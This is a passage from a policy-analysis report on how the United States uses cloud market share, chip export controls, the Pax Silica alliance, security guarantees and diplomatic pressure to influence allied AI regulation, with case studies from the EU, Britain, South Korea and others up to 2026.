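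To estimate Washington's total legal reach, Richardson and colleagues started with the 54 per cent of world computing capacity that an industry research firm places on American soil. They then added 48 per cent of the rest:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

The 76 per cent could be too high or too low. It treats all investment with no known operator as out of reach. If American companies account for three-quarters of that investment, as they do where the operator is known, the total rises to almost 90 per cent. But the 54 per cent comes from a count of hyperscale data centres, the very large ones in which American companies are strongest, so it probably overstates the American share of all computing. China also discloses little about its data centres, and the sample ends in the third quarter of 2024.

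A legal claim does not guarantee control, either. Richardson and colleagues expect that Washington would have to negotiate with host countries before using operators to enforce its policies. If Washington did use them, American cloud companies could keep records of large training runs, check what AI developers reported about their computing use, and cut off developers that broke American rules. Those rules could then apply in an allied country that had not adopted them.

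More recent figures for Europe cover the whole cloud market, including ordinary business computing. American companies hold about 70 per cent of it and European companies 15 per cent, according to *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026) by the Spanish research foundation Funcas. In May 2026 Steptoe put the share of the three largest American companies at over 70 per cent.

### Three changes to chip policy

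Biden's Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before he left office. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that the rule required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for close allies. Although the EU is a single market, the rule let ten members, including Germany, France and the Netherlands, buy chips freely but limited how many Poland, Portugal and 15 others could import. It also controlled exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models.

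Buyers outside the favoured group could get more chips if they accepted what Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* calls "certain safety and security mitigations". These were mainly precautions against theft and diversion, which an ally could take with or without a strict AI law. Washington also offered to double the chip limit for governments that aligned their export controls, clean energy and technology security with American policy, but it did not require them to align their AI regulation.

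Companies and partner governments protested. On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). Poland and Portugal therefore never faced the limits.

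The American AI exports programme, which Trump ordered that July, instead promoted sales. The order directed officials to help partner countries develop "pro-innovation" rules and to analyse regulations that might hold back American products. That gives American diplomats a reason to lobby against an ally's AI law, but the order does not direct them to refuse a sale if the lobbying fails.

A new control followed in November 2026. It concerns companies that rent American chips in a third country because US rules stop them from buying the chips at home. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, presented it as a way to prevent such companies from circumventing existing restrictions. The details are in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026):

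- A supplier of advanced chips needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the department's measure of chip power. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 design, would reach that level.
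- Data centres that share workloads count as one.
- Operators that already serve such customers on this scale have 90 days to get a licence.

The US restrictions on AI chip sales abroad depend on where a data centre's customer has its headquarters, although Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, describes them as restrictions on data centres located in embargoed countries. A data centre in Frankfurt with a large Chinese tenant could therefore need a licence for its next delivery of chips. To comply, its operator would have to investigate who owned its customers, even though no European parliament had voted on the American rule.

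The department also required licences for chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it thought the chips were more likely to be diverted to other countries from there. It exempted many purchases by companies with American headquarters, as long as the exporter reported them. Microsoft could therefore build a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor could, which should increase the share of foreign data centres run by American operators.

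Malaysia had accepted strict limits on its digital rules in its 2025 trade agreement, and Singapore had joined Washington's supply-chain group, Pax Silica. This cooperation may have helped them in other areas, but both still faced the licence requirement for chips. Washington also removed the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights, though officials had shown with the June order that they could block a model by letter.

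None of these measures made an ally's access to chips depend on its AI law. The closest thing was Trump's August 2025 threat to limit chip exports over digital taxes and platform rules. The department does not seem to have included that threat in any later export control. Even if it had, an ally could have kept its AI safety rules and still bought chips.

### What Pax Silica asks of its members

The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to build AI supply chains that depend less on China. Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, counts 24 member countries plus the EU and Taiwan. He reports criticism that the group is non-binding and unfocused, and that its membership is inconsistent because it leaves out Canada and Mexico. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, members affirm a shared commitment to prosperity, technological progress and economic security, and recognise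 that "trustworthy systems" are essential to their security. A government with an AI safety law could cite that phrase to defend the law.

A second text, the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, comes closer to regulation. Thirty-five governments signed it on the sidelines of the June 2026 summit in Washington. The signatories only "express our desire" for an approach that promotes entrepreneurship and innovation, which is softer than the commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation that MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes. A government could sign it and still require safety tests. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) adds that the signatories will explore exporting packages of AI technology together, so signing may help a country take part in the American exports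 programme.

The EU joined Pax Silica on 25 June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). Reiners reports that France had held this up until it received informal assurances that members would not have to copy American chip export controls. The main worry was ASML, a Dutch company that makes chip-production machines. This suggests European governments feared being drawn into American policy on China more than they feared for the AI Act.

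Washington's demands over China have since grown. In August, Stanciuc's *Pax Silica* (2026) reported that a draft American letter warned the 35 signatories that they could not also join China's rival AI framework. The choice was not urgent for the EU, which had received no formal invitation from the Chinese organisation as of 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *EU Joins U.S.-Led Pax Silica* (2026).

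In November the State Department tried to turn the group into a broader economic security pact. EU countries objected to vague definitions, to the term "superintelligence" and to risks to their regulatory autonomy, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). The last objection implies that some of them thought a supply chain pact could eventually constrain their laws.

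The United States, India and eight other countries, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia, signed the San Francisco Declaration (Deccan Chronicle, 2026; Park, 2026). Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who leads the initiative, expected Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign a week later. The signatories promised to protect sensitive AI technology from hostile actors (Park, 2026). Safety testing could help them keep this promise, because a test can reveal how easily someone could steal or misuse a model.

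### What Washington needs from its allies

The United States designs the best AI chips but cannot make them alone. TSMC manufactures most of them in Taiwan. SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, make most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and Japanese companies supply specialised chemicals and production equipment. ASML is the only company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. It relies on two German suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf.

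In principle, each of these is a chokepoint that an ally could use against Washington. Steptoe suggests that the EU could use its anti-coercion instrument to stop shipments of ASML's machines. But many of those machines go to Taiwan and South Korea, so a ban would hurt other allies before it hurt Nvidia. ASML also needs American components, and Washington could respond by withholding chips that Europe cannot replace. The threat might deter an extreme American measure, such as a complete cut-off, but it is too drastic for a dispute over one digital rule.

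Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would weaken this leverage. The bill would extend American controls on chipmaking equipment to European companies. The Dutch government lobbied against it in June, and on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers. EU trade commissioner Šefčovič said there that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Xinhua is China's state news agency and has an interest in disputes between the US and Europe, but it was repeating Politico's reporting, and Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026) also reports his opposition.

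If the bill passes, the assurances that persuaded France to let the EU into Pax Silica will be worth little, because informal promises from officials do not bind Congress. For the same reason, an ally that softened an AI rule in return for an informal promise of chips would take a considerable risk.

### Europe's tech sovereignty package

The Commission launched its tech sovereignty package in early June 2026. In a May preview, Steptoe expected two main laws. The Cloud and AI Development Act was meant to triple "sovereign" European cloud capacity within seven years. It would speed up permits for data centres and might favour European companies in public contracts. A second law would let the Commission invest directly in chip factories. The Commission also plans up to seven AI "gigafactories", which are very large data centres for AI. EconoTimes reports that in early 2027 the Commission should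 choose the companies that will build them.

These plans would reduce Europe's reliance on American cloud operators far more than its reliance on American chips. The CLOUD Act would generally not let Washington demand data from a gigafactory run by a French company. But the gigafactory would almost certainly use American-designed chips, so the November rule would still cover new deliveries if the operator took on large Chinese customers. Steptoe notes that no European company can manufacture AI chips like Nvidia's, and that the EU is on course to hold only 11.7 per cent of the global semiconductor value chain by 2030.

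In a State Department blog post, Helberg dismissed Europe's pursuit of tech sovereignty as backward and counterproductive, according to Reiners. He had earlier told the Financial Times that "digital sovereignty" would lead countries to duplicate investment, and he offered Pax Silica as the alternative, according to Brussels Report's *EU joins US-led Pax Silica initiative* (2026). He has a point about cost. Funcas, which does not speak for the US government, also thinks Europe's main problem is lack of scale and warns against relying on national champions and subsidies.

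Reiners objects that Helberg never addressed why Europeans want sovereignty. Duplicating American services is wasteful if the supplier is certain to stay, but otherwise it works as insurance. Suppose European cloud services cost an extra €1 billion a year and would prevent a €20 billion loss in an American cut-off. They would be worth buying if the yearly risk of a cut-off exceeded 5 per cent. Washington could therefore weaken the case for the package most easily by making a cut-off less likely, which is what the EU asked for in June.

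### Whether dependence weakens regulation

Funcas argues that the proposal to delay parts of the AI Act probably reflected a fear that strict rules, combined with dependence on American infrastructure, would further disadvantage European companies. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The article Funcas cites describes European chief executives asking for a pause, which is mainly evidence of domestic lobbying. No one appears to have reported that Washington offered chips, or threatened to withhold them, in return for the delay.

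Differences between allies also count against a simple link between dependence on American technology and lighter AI regulation. All of them rely on American-designed chips, so that reliance cannot explain why the EU has an AI Act and Britain has no general law on frontier AI. At most, it makes them all somewhat more cautious about regulating. The EU passed the strictest AI law of any ally while American companies dominated its cloud market.

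Allies have spoken out despite their dependence on American technology. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). But a joint statement is much less risky than a law, and Washington had just begun vetting frontier models itself, so the signatories had less reason to fear its reaction.

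The claim that dependence provokes a search for alternatives has more concrete evidence, though most of it is small in scale. Germany's domestic intelligence agency chose ArgonOS, a European competitor to the American data-analysis company Palantir. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein requires its public bodies to phase in alternatives for operating systems, email and cloud services, and Amsterdam began a similar effort after the sanctions on the International Criminal Court. These measures reduce the harm that a cloud cut-off could do to a government office, but they don't provide a substitute for Nvidia's chips.

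The best measurements come from China, a rival that Washington has cut off. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, measured how often developers copied open-source language-model projects to work on them. Around major US policy events, weekly copies rose by 0.143 per project among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones. The gap was widest around export controls on computing. Jin and colleagues treat this as an association, and Beijing had been promoting open source since 2015, so the controls may have sped up a shift already under way.

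Allies will probably react less strongly than China, because they have faced a risk of losing access but few actual losses. They also have fewer alternatives. The Trump administration relaxed controls on Nvidia's sales to China in 2025 partly because it feared losing the market to Huawei, a Chinese chip supplier. Europe has no equivalent of Huawei, so its threat to buy elsewhere is much less credible for chips than for cloud services. New European capacity will take years to arrive even if the Commission meets its targets, and until then an ally that wants to regulate American labs will have to keep buying American chips.

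## Security guarantees and intelligence ties

Most of the allies that buy American chips also rely on the American military. Canada, Britain and most EU members belong to NATO, whose members promise to treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and Japan, South Korea and Australia have separate security treaties with the United States. Washington also supplies Ukraine with intelligence and weapons, and many European governments think their own safety depends on Ukraine holding out. A government that fears losing this help may accept poor terms on trade or technology to keep Washington friendly, often without an explicit demand.

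European officials have admitted to doing this over tariffs. Nobody seems to have produced comparable evidence for an AI rule.

### Why a small risk counts for a lot

In the earlier inequality, a threat to withdraw protection has a low probability, p, and a very high cost, C. The economists Burilkov and Wolff estimated in 2025 that Europe would need to spend about €250 billion more a year in the short term to defend itself without the United States. On the earlier assumptions, a 30 per cent chance of a ten-point tariff rise had an expected cost of €5.8 billion a year. If losing American protection cost €250 billion a year, increasing the chance of losing it by only 2.3 percentage points would add the same expected cost.

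The comparison is rough because some of the defence money would go to European companies, which lowers the true cost, while a war that weaker defences failed to deter would raise it enormously.

Few officials would believe a US threat to abandon Poland over a rule on app stores. The threat would also be poorly targeted, because the EU makes the digital rules while NATO provides the defence, and their memberships differ. Ireland and Austria helped to pass the Digital Markets Act but have no American guarantee to lose, while Turkey has the guarantee but no vote on EU laws. The United States also uses its bases in Germany for operations in the Middle East, so leaving them would hurt Washington too. Vague worry about American commitment probably influences allies more than a specific threat, which a government could examine and find implausible.

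### What officials said about Turnberry

On 28 July 2025, the day after the Turnberry deal, Maroš Šefčovič defended it to reporters who thought it unbalanced. "It's about security. It's about Ukraine," he said, according to the European Commission's transcript, adding that he could not go into everything the two sides had discussed. He also thought the 30 per cent tariff Trump had threatened would practically stop transatlantic trade and could eliminate hundreds of thousands of jobs.

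Sabine Weyand, the head of the Commission's trade department, was blunter a month later. Brussels Signal's *What negotiations?* (2025) quotes her telling the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung that she had not used the word "negotiation" because there hadn't been one. Harici's *EU admits no real tariff negotiations with the US, only strategic compromise* reports her saying that the EU had been under great pressure to steady relations with Washington quickly, above all over security guarantees. *EU Security Concerns and the U.S.-EU Trade Deal* (2025) also quotes her describing a decision inside the EU to "hold the U.S. close to us in security terms".

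António Costa, who chairs the meetings of EU leaders, made the same argument in a speech in Slovenia. He said that escalating the dispute over tariffs while Russia was threatening the EU's eastern border would have been "an imprudent risk" (European Council, *Bled Strategic Forum*, 2025).

None of these officials said that Trump had threatened anything, but Bernd Lange, who chairs the European Parliament's trade committee, did. *EU Security Concerns and the U.S.-EU Trade Deal* quotes, in translation, an interview in which he said Trump had repeatedly hinted in Scotland that the United States could end its support for Ukraine if Europe refused his terms. Lange wasn't in the room and had called the deal unbalanced, but he said Šefčovič had confirmed the story to him. Ursula von der Leyen, who was in the room, denied any link between trade and security.

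Her denial is weak evidence, because admitting to linkage would have made the deal she had signed look coerced. Weyand's account embarrassed her own institution, which normally makes an insider more believable. But it also gave the Commission an excuse, because conceding to protect Ukraine looks better than being outbargained.

*Geoeconomic Turn in the US-EU Relationship* (Ahmadi, 2026) argues instead that Washington used access to its market to extract the concessions. Switzerland's experience supports this explanation. It is neutral and has no American guarantee, yet in November 2025 it agreed to a deal with the same 15 per cent tariff and promised that Swiss companies would invest $200 billion in the United States. The tariff threat could therefore have been enough to make the EU negotiate, while fear for Ukraine may explain why it gave way quickly and without retaliating.

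Šefčovič said at his press conference that he expected the EU to need €40 billion of American AI chips. He counted access to them among the deal's achievements, and nobody asked him about the AI Act.

### Threats over platform rules

Some American politicians have directly linked US support for NATO to European technology rules. In September 2024, JD Vance, then a vice-presidential candidate, told the podcaster Shawn Ryan that if NATO wanted continued American support, Europeans should respect free speech, because "American power comes with certain strings attached". He cited a letter from an EU official to Elon Musk, the owner of X, which he described as a threat to arrest Musk for giving Trump a platform. No EU official had made that threat, according to Mediaite's *JD Vance Says U.S. Support For NATO Should Be Linked to EU*.

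After the European Commission fined X under the Digital Services Act in December 2025, Christopher Landau, the US deputy secretary of state, complained that the same countries ask for American protection when they wear their "NATO hats" and work against American interests when they wear their "EU hats". He wrote that this could not continue, according to Reuters' *Senior US diplomat calls EU policies bad for trans-Atlantic partnership* (2025). Mike Lee, a Republican senator who wants the United States to leave NATO, asked what consequences the EU should face. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Europe's X Fine is Fueling GOP Angst Toward NATO*, sees these remarks as a new way to put pressure on governments that regulate technology companies.

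Landau pressed Europe without naming a rule it had to repeal or a date by which the United States would act. A fuller version of his post, which Interfax-Ukraine quotes, lists censorship, climate policy, open borders, taxation by international bodies and support for Cuba, but not AI regulation. Despite this pressure, the European Commission fined Google seven months later.

### The threats Trump made

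Trump himself has used American protection as leverage more than once, and asked for something other than a change in technology rules each time.

The most effective use of intelligence sharing as leverage involved a country without a treaty guarantee. In March 2025, after a public quarrel with President Volodymyr Zelensky, the United States stopped sharing some intelligence with Ukraine. It resumed about a week later, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire. Allies could see from this how quickly Washington can withdraw intelligence and how soon a government at war has to respond.

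In April 2026, the Financial Times reported that Trump had threatened to stop supplying weapons for Ukraine unless European countries helped reopen the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran had closed during its war with the United States and Israel (Kyiv Independent's *Trump threatened Europe over Strait of Hormuz* (2026)). European governments pay for these weapons through a NATO scheme. Several governments had already refused to send ships. After the threat and urging from NATO Secretary-General Mark Rutte, France, Germany, Britain and others issued a statement, according to The Jerusalem Post.

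Trump used tariff threats to seek control of Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO member. In January 2026, Denmark and seven European allies sent small groups of soldiers to the island to show support, and he threatened all eight with new tariffs (Cook, *EU seeks to reassure a Trump-rattled Greenland*, 2026). He dropped the threat on 21 January after agreeing with NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte on what he called a framework for Arctic security (PBS News, *Trump cancels tariff threat over Greenland*, 2026). In July he revived the claim, according to Euronews (*Trump's new Greenland threat triggers Europe's unhealed trauma*, 2026). By September the US, Denmark and Greenland were about to sign a security agreement, which former Swedish prime minister Carl Bildt regarded as a reversal for Trump (GZERO Media, *Trump climbs down on Greenland*, 2026).

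In May, after Chancellor Friedrich Merz criticised the Iran war, Trump announced that he would withdraw 5,000 American troops from Germany. Around the same time, he threatened a 25 per cent tariff on European cars. In *Donald Trump's EU car tariffs 'targeting Germany,' says key German MEP* (Corlin, 2026), Lange calls the tariff political and aimed at Germany. The tariff threat was a punishment for Merz's criticism of the war, and no digital law would have prevented it.

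These episodes also raise q, the chance that the United States penalizes a government even after it yields. A government that softened its AI rules to keep American troops could still lose them over an unrelated matter, such as a comment on Iran.

### Whether any of it reached AI rules

The EU's reliance on US security may have contributed to the delay of its high-risk AI rules, but published analyses point to other causes. The Commission proposed the delay less than four months after the Turnberry trade deal, and officials who had just accepted bad terms to keep Washington engaged in Ukraine might well have preferred not to provoke it over AI. *Thrown under the omnibus*, a commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations, points to Draghi's report on competitiveness, pressure from European business and a wish to placate Washington over trade, and does not mention defence. *Europe's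 regulatory double bind* (Perugini, 2026) argues that outside pressure played a part but concludes that public sources cannot establish how much.

Perugini also cites an April 2026 remark by Helberg, who leads Pax Silica, blaming the DMA for "90 percent of issues" in US-EU cooperation on AI. The remark shows that American attention lay on the regulation of services such as app stores and search engines, even for an official whose job was AI cooperation.

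The European Parliament's behaviour is further evidence against a security motive. It paused the Turnberry legislation when Trump threatened countries over Greenland, but it does not appear to have held up the AI Omnibus for the same reason. It approved both in June 2026. If members had seen the AI delay as a favour to Washington, they would have had good reason to withhold it too. They probably saw the delay as a matter for European companies.

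The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so allies have no military reason to weaken it. A European army can adopt American AI for targeting or logistics without any change to the Act's rules on civilian uses such as hiring software.

### Japan, South Korea and Australia

The Trump administration made security part of its tariff policy for every trading partner. Before he became Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent proposed green, yellow and red tariff levels based on how closely a country aligned with American security concerns, according to Responsible Statecraft. An opinion article in National Security Journal argues that fear of abandonment led Japan and South Korea to accept lopsided deals in 2025. That seems likely, though both countries also had large car industries to protect from American tariffs.

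South Korea comes closest to a written exchange of security support for digital rules. Its joint fact sheet with the United States, from November 2025, covers both subjects. The United States approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines, and South Korea promised to raise defence spending to 3.5 per cent of GDP and to buy $25 billion of American military equipment by 2030. No clause makes the submarines conditional on the digital rules, but a Korean minister who wanted to pass a strict platform law would have to consider both the defence and the digital commitments.

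This pressure also has clear limits. South Korea brought its AI law into force two months later, on schedule. Australia is counting on American submarines under AUKUS, its defence pact with Britain and the United States, but in December 2025 it began enforcing a ban on social media accounts for children under 16, which mainly affects American platforms. Britain, Canada and Germany are all covered by the same NATO guarantee, but only Germany, through the EU, has a comprehensive AI law.

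### British intelligence and the testing of models

Britain has an unusually close security relationship with the United States. The two countries have shared intercepted communications since the 1940s, through an arrangement known as Five Eyes that now includes Canada, Australia and New Zealand. If Washington used intelligence to influence allied technology policy, Britain would be a natural place to look for evidence.

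The United States has tried before to use intelligence ties to change an ally's technology policy, but the threat didn't work by itself. In January 2020, despite American warnings that the decision could endanger intelligence-sharing, Britain allowed Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, to supply up to 35 per cent of the less sensitive parts of its 5G networks. In May the US Commerce Department cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. Two months later Britain banned new purchases of Huawei's 5G equipment from the end of the year and ordered operators to remove what they had by 2027. Ministers said the chip controls had made the equipment's security too hard to guarantee, although a revolt by their own members of parliament also pushed them towards the ban.

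AI testing began as ordinary scientific cooperation. The British and American institutes signed an agreement in April 2024 and jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI later that year. Trump's order of June 2026 brought testing closer to intelligence work, because its tests are classified and the National Security Agency (NSA) has a role in them. AISI, the British institute, would presumably need the NSA's consent, or help from GCHQ, its British counterpart, to see those tests, so the United States could now withhold them from Britain.

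No one appears to have reported a US threat to withhold intelligence over a British AI law. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 while the Tech Prosperity Deal was still stalled, so the dispute over taxes and online safety did not stop its work. AISI worries about losing early access to models mainly because the labs could withdraw it. In June, Washington refused Downing Street an exemption from the order on Anthropic's models, despite the two countries' intelligence ties.

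### What research on alliances has found

No study seems to test directly whether countries that depend more on a protector make larger trade concessions to it, though some address related questions.

*Linkage Diplomacy* (Davis 2009) examines negotiations between Britain and Japan during their alliance of 1902 to 1923. Britain, the stronger partner, gave Japan favourable economic treatment to strengthen the alliance. This became harder as their companies competed. In tariff talks, where business had more influence on policy, negotiators used the alliance as leverage to demand equal treatment. A close study of one pair of countries can show how security and economic issues become linked, but not how often. If the pattern holds today, Washington will probably link security protection to the rules its companies complain about loudest: the DSA, the DMA and digital taxes.

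Paul Poast's *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (2012) compares similar European alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945, including ones that failed, with and without an offer of trade benefits. The offers made agreement substantially more likely. Trade benefits can evidently help secure an alliance, which makes it plausible that a government would also make concessions to keep one, though the finding doesn't establish this.

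In *The U.S. Burden-Sharing Dilemma*, published in The National Interest, Brian Blankenship argues that American pressure on allies to spend more on their own defence works when they fear abandonment. He also finds that Washington has a reason to hold back, because allies that can defend themselves are harder to influence. His argument is about military spending, which an ally may want to raise anyway when its protector looks unreliable, whereas dropping a regulation does not make a country safer if the Americans leave.

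A promise made under this kind of pressure can fail, as an older case shows. President Richard Nixon wanted Japan to restrict its textile exports, and he linked this to the return of Okinawa, a Japanese island under American control since the Second World War. Prime Minister Eisaku Sato gave assurances in 1969, but Japanese industry and the trade ministry resisted. Japan signed a textile agreement only in October 1971, after Nixon had threatened to impose quotas. A leader who makes a concession for the sake of security still needs support from people with other priorities. For a concession on the AI Act, that would mean winning support among the EU's 27 governments and in the European Parliament.

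### Opinion in Europe and Canada

Threats to protection can also raise D, the domestic cost of yielding. The European Council on Foreign Relations commissioned a poll across 21 countries in November 2025, before the tariff threat over Greenland. Only 16 per cent of respondents in the EU saw the United States as an ally, and 20 per cent saw it as a rival or an enemy. In a Pew survey in spring 2025, 59 per cent of Canadians named the United States as their country's greatest threat and 55 per cent named it as the most important ally, so many must have given both answers.

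Survey experiments give better evidence of cause and effect. When Europeans consider an American threat to leave NATO, they become less supportive of continued defence cooperation within it and more attracted to European autonomy. American criticism of low defence spending does make them more supportive of raising it. American pressure may therefore increase defence spending while reducing the goodwill Washington would need on other subjects.

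Opinion among politicians and policy experts has shifted too. Lange said in May that the mood in the EU had changed since the dispute over Greenland, and he thought Germany was beginning to accept the tougher safeguards in the Turnberry legislation that it had resisted. SWP, a Berlin institute that advises the German government, concluded in March 2026 that Europe could no longer rely on its alliance with the United States. None of these findings is specifically about AI rules, but a politician who proposed weakening those rules to please Washington would now have to face voters with these views.

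### Why the influence is hard to measure

The influence of security guarantees on AI regulation is harder to trace than that of tariff threats, which come with a rate and a date. Reliance on American protection is constant, so it can't easily explain why a government acted in one month and not another. The fear of losing that protection does change, but officials rarely write it down. An ally that drops an AI proposal because it needs American missiles also has a reason to hide its motive, since admitting it would reveal its weakness to Russia or North Korea as well as to Washington.

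*EU Security Concerns and the U.S.-EU Trade Deal* suggests asking officials, once they are free to talk, whether they ever considered giving up American security support to avoid trade concessions. It also proposes comparing Japan and South Korea, which depend on the United States for defence, with Vietnam and Indonesia, which do not. The same comparison would work for AI rules if it accounted for how much each country exports to the United States.

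US policy may weaken this channel before anyone has measured it. The national security strategy of December 2025 told allies to take primary responsibility for their own regions. If European countries did so, they would have less to lose from an American withdrawal. Besch and Varma, in *Will American Power in Europe Run Out?*, expect that technological dependence may then overtake security as Washington's greatest source of leverage. European countries that had paid for their own defense could therefore still find it hard to regulate the companies that supply their AI.

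## Speeches, embassy lobbying and refusals to sign

The easiest way for Washington to influence an ally's AI rules is to complain about them. American officials have done so in speeches, private letters and instructions to embassies. They have also barred Europeans involved in digital regulation from the United States and declined to sign international declarations on AI. None of these methods costs an allied economy anything by itself, so they work mainly by raising p in the earlier inequality, the ally's estimate of the chance that more painful measures will follow.

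### Vance's speech in Paris

France and India hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, three weeks after Trump took office. It was the third in a series that Britain started at Bletchley Park in 2023 to discuss the dangers of advanced AI. Vance spoke for about 15 minutes on the second day. He began by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025).

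He argued that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and that overregulation would stop innovators from taking necessary risks. He also warned that the companies asking for safety regulation often already dominate the market, so governments should check whom a rule benefits. This warning has some force, because a large lab can afford lawyers and compliance staff that a start-up cannot. It applies less well to the rules Washington has fought hardest, the DMA and the strictest parts of the DSA, because they cover only very large platforms, whose owners have mostly opposed them.

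Vance named two EU laws. He said the DSA made American companies police "so-called misinformation", and that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, imposed such high costs on small companies that some simply blocked European users. He did not name the AI Act, although its first prohibitions had taken effect nine days earlier.

He promised that the most powerful AI systems would be built in the United States with chips designed and manufactured there. He offered allies a partnership but warned them against cheap, subsidised technology from authoritarian states, clearly meaning China, and gave CCTV cameras and 5G equipment as examples.

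Vance invited other countries to follow the American model if it made sense for them, but said the administration was troubled by reports that foreign governments were thinking of "tightening the screws" on American technology companies, which America "cannot and will not accept". He gave no deadline and named no penalty. Ten days later, Trump told the US Trade Representative to consider reopening the cases on digital services taxes, which gave people a reason to take the speech seriously.

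### What the declaration contained

Most of the governments at the summit signed a *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. They agreed on broad priorities, such as wider access to AI, less market concentration and AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy". They also welcomed modest projects, including an incubator for AI in the public interest, an observatory on AI's energy use and a network of observatories on jobs. On safety, they commended the earlier summits and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there. The statement set no limits on dangerous capabilities and placed no obligations on developers.

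At Seoul in 2024, governments and companies expected the Paris summit to define the levels of risk that would require international action. TVC News reports that the Paris summit "went the other way", and that Anthropic called it a missed opportunity. Semafor's headline, *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025), is therefore rather misleading in calling the text a safety declaration.

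The speech did not cause this. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) contains a draft dated 7 February that is almost identical to the final version. One of the few changes replaced a sentence about mapping existing work on AI governance with one taking note of discussions in international forums. American negotiators may have influenced earlier drafts, but France had begun steering the summit towards investment and public-interest projects in 2024, while Biden was still president.

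The list of signatories published by the Prime Minister of Canada contains 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives a total of 64. China, India, all 27 EU members, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Australia signed. Of the allies compared here, only Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign.

### Why Britain refused

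Britain and the United States gave different reasons for not signing the Paris AI summit declaration. Vance objected to excessive regulation and to censorship. A spokesman for Keir Starmer, then prime minister, said the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and avoided "harder questions" on national security, according to *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025). By this account, Britain thought the text did too little. The British government said it agreed with much of the declaration, and it signed separate summit agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity.

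The explanation is believable, since Britain founded the summit series to deal with the risks that the Paris text passed over. But a government that wanted to please Washington would also have looked for a separate reason not to sign. The Guardian reported that Starmer's spokesman said he was not aware of the American position, which is hard to believe on the day of Vance's speech. It also quoted an unnamed Labour MP who thought Britain had little choice but to follow the United States, because American labs might otherwise stop working with Britain's safety institute.

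Canada and Australia depend on American intelligence much as Britain does, yet both signed the Paris AI summit declaration that Britain refused, so this dependence did not force a refusal. Britain differed in that its AI institute needed voluntary access to American models and its government hoped for a trade deal and investment in AI. Either could have made Britain more eager than the others to agree with Washington, even without a request from Vance.

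### The weeks after Paris

The month between Trump's inauguration and his order on digital taxes is the best period to look for the effect of words alone. Trump was already announcing tariffs on steel and Canadian goods but had not yet connected tariffs to digital rules. Three changes in allied AI policy closely followed the speech.

In the annual work programme it adopted on 11 February, the day Vance spoke, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the AI Liability Directive, a 2022 proposal to make it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation. The Commission said it saw no prospect of agreement among member states and the Parliament, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, denied that American pressure had played a part. The speech itself is unlikely to have prompted the withdrawal, because officials spend months preparing the work programme,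 but they had known since November that Trump was coming back.

Macron and Ursula von der Leyen both promised less red tape at the summit, Hallam reports. They spoke on the same day as Vance, about a problem that Draghi had described five months earlier. Kevin Roose of the New York Times, quoted by Semafor, observed at the summit that Europe seemed to be "having second thoughts" about its tough laws. Vance seems to have joined a European argument that the deregulators were already winning, although *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, credited him with changing the global debate.

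In Britain, the AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute three days after the speech, and the planned bill on frontier models was delayed. The name change did not alter any company's obligations. The bill's delay is a more plausible example of American influence, but the delays had begun under Biden.

### The letter about the code of practice

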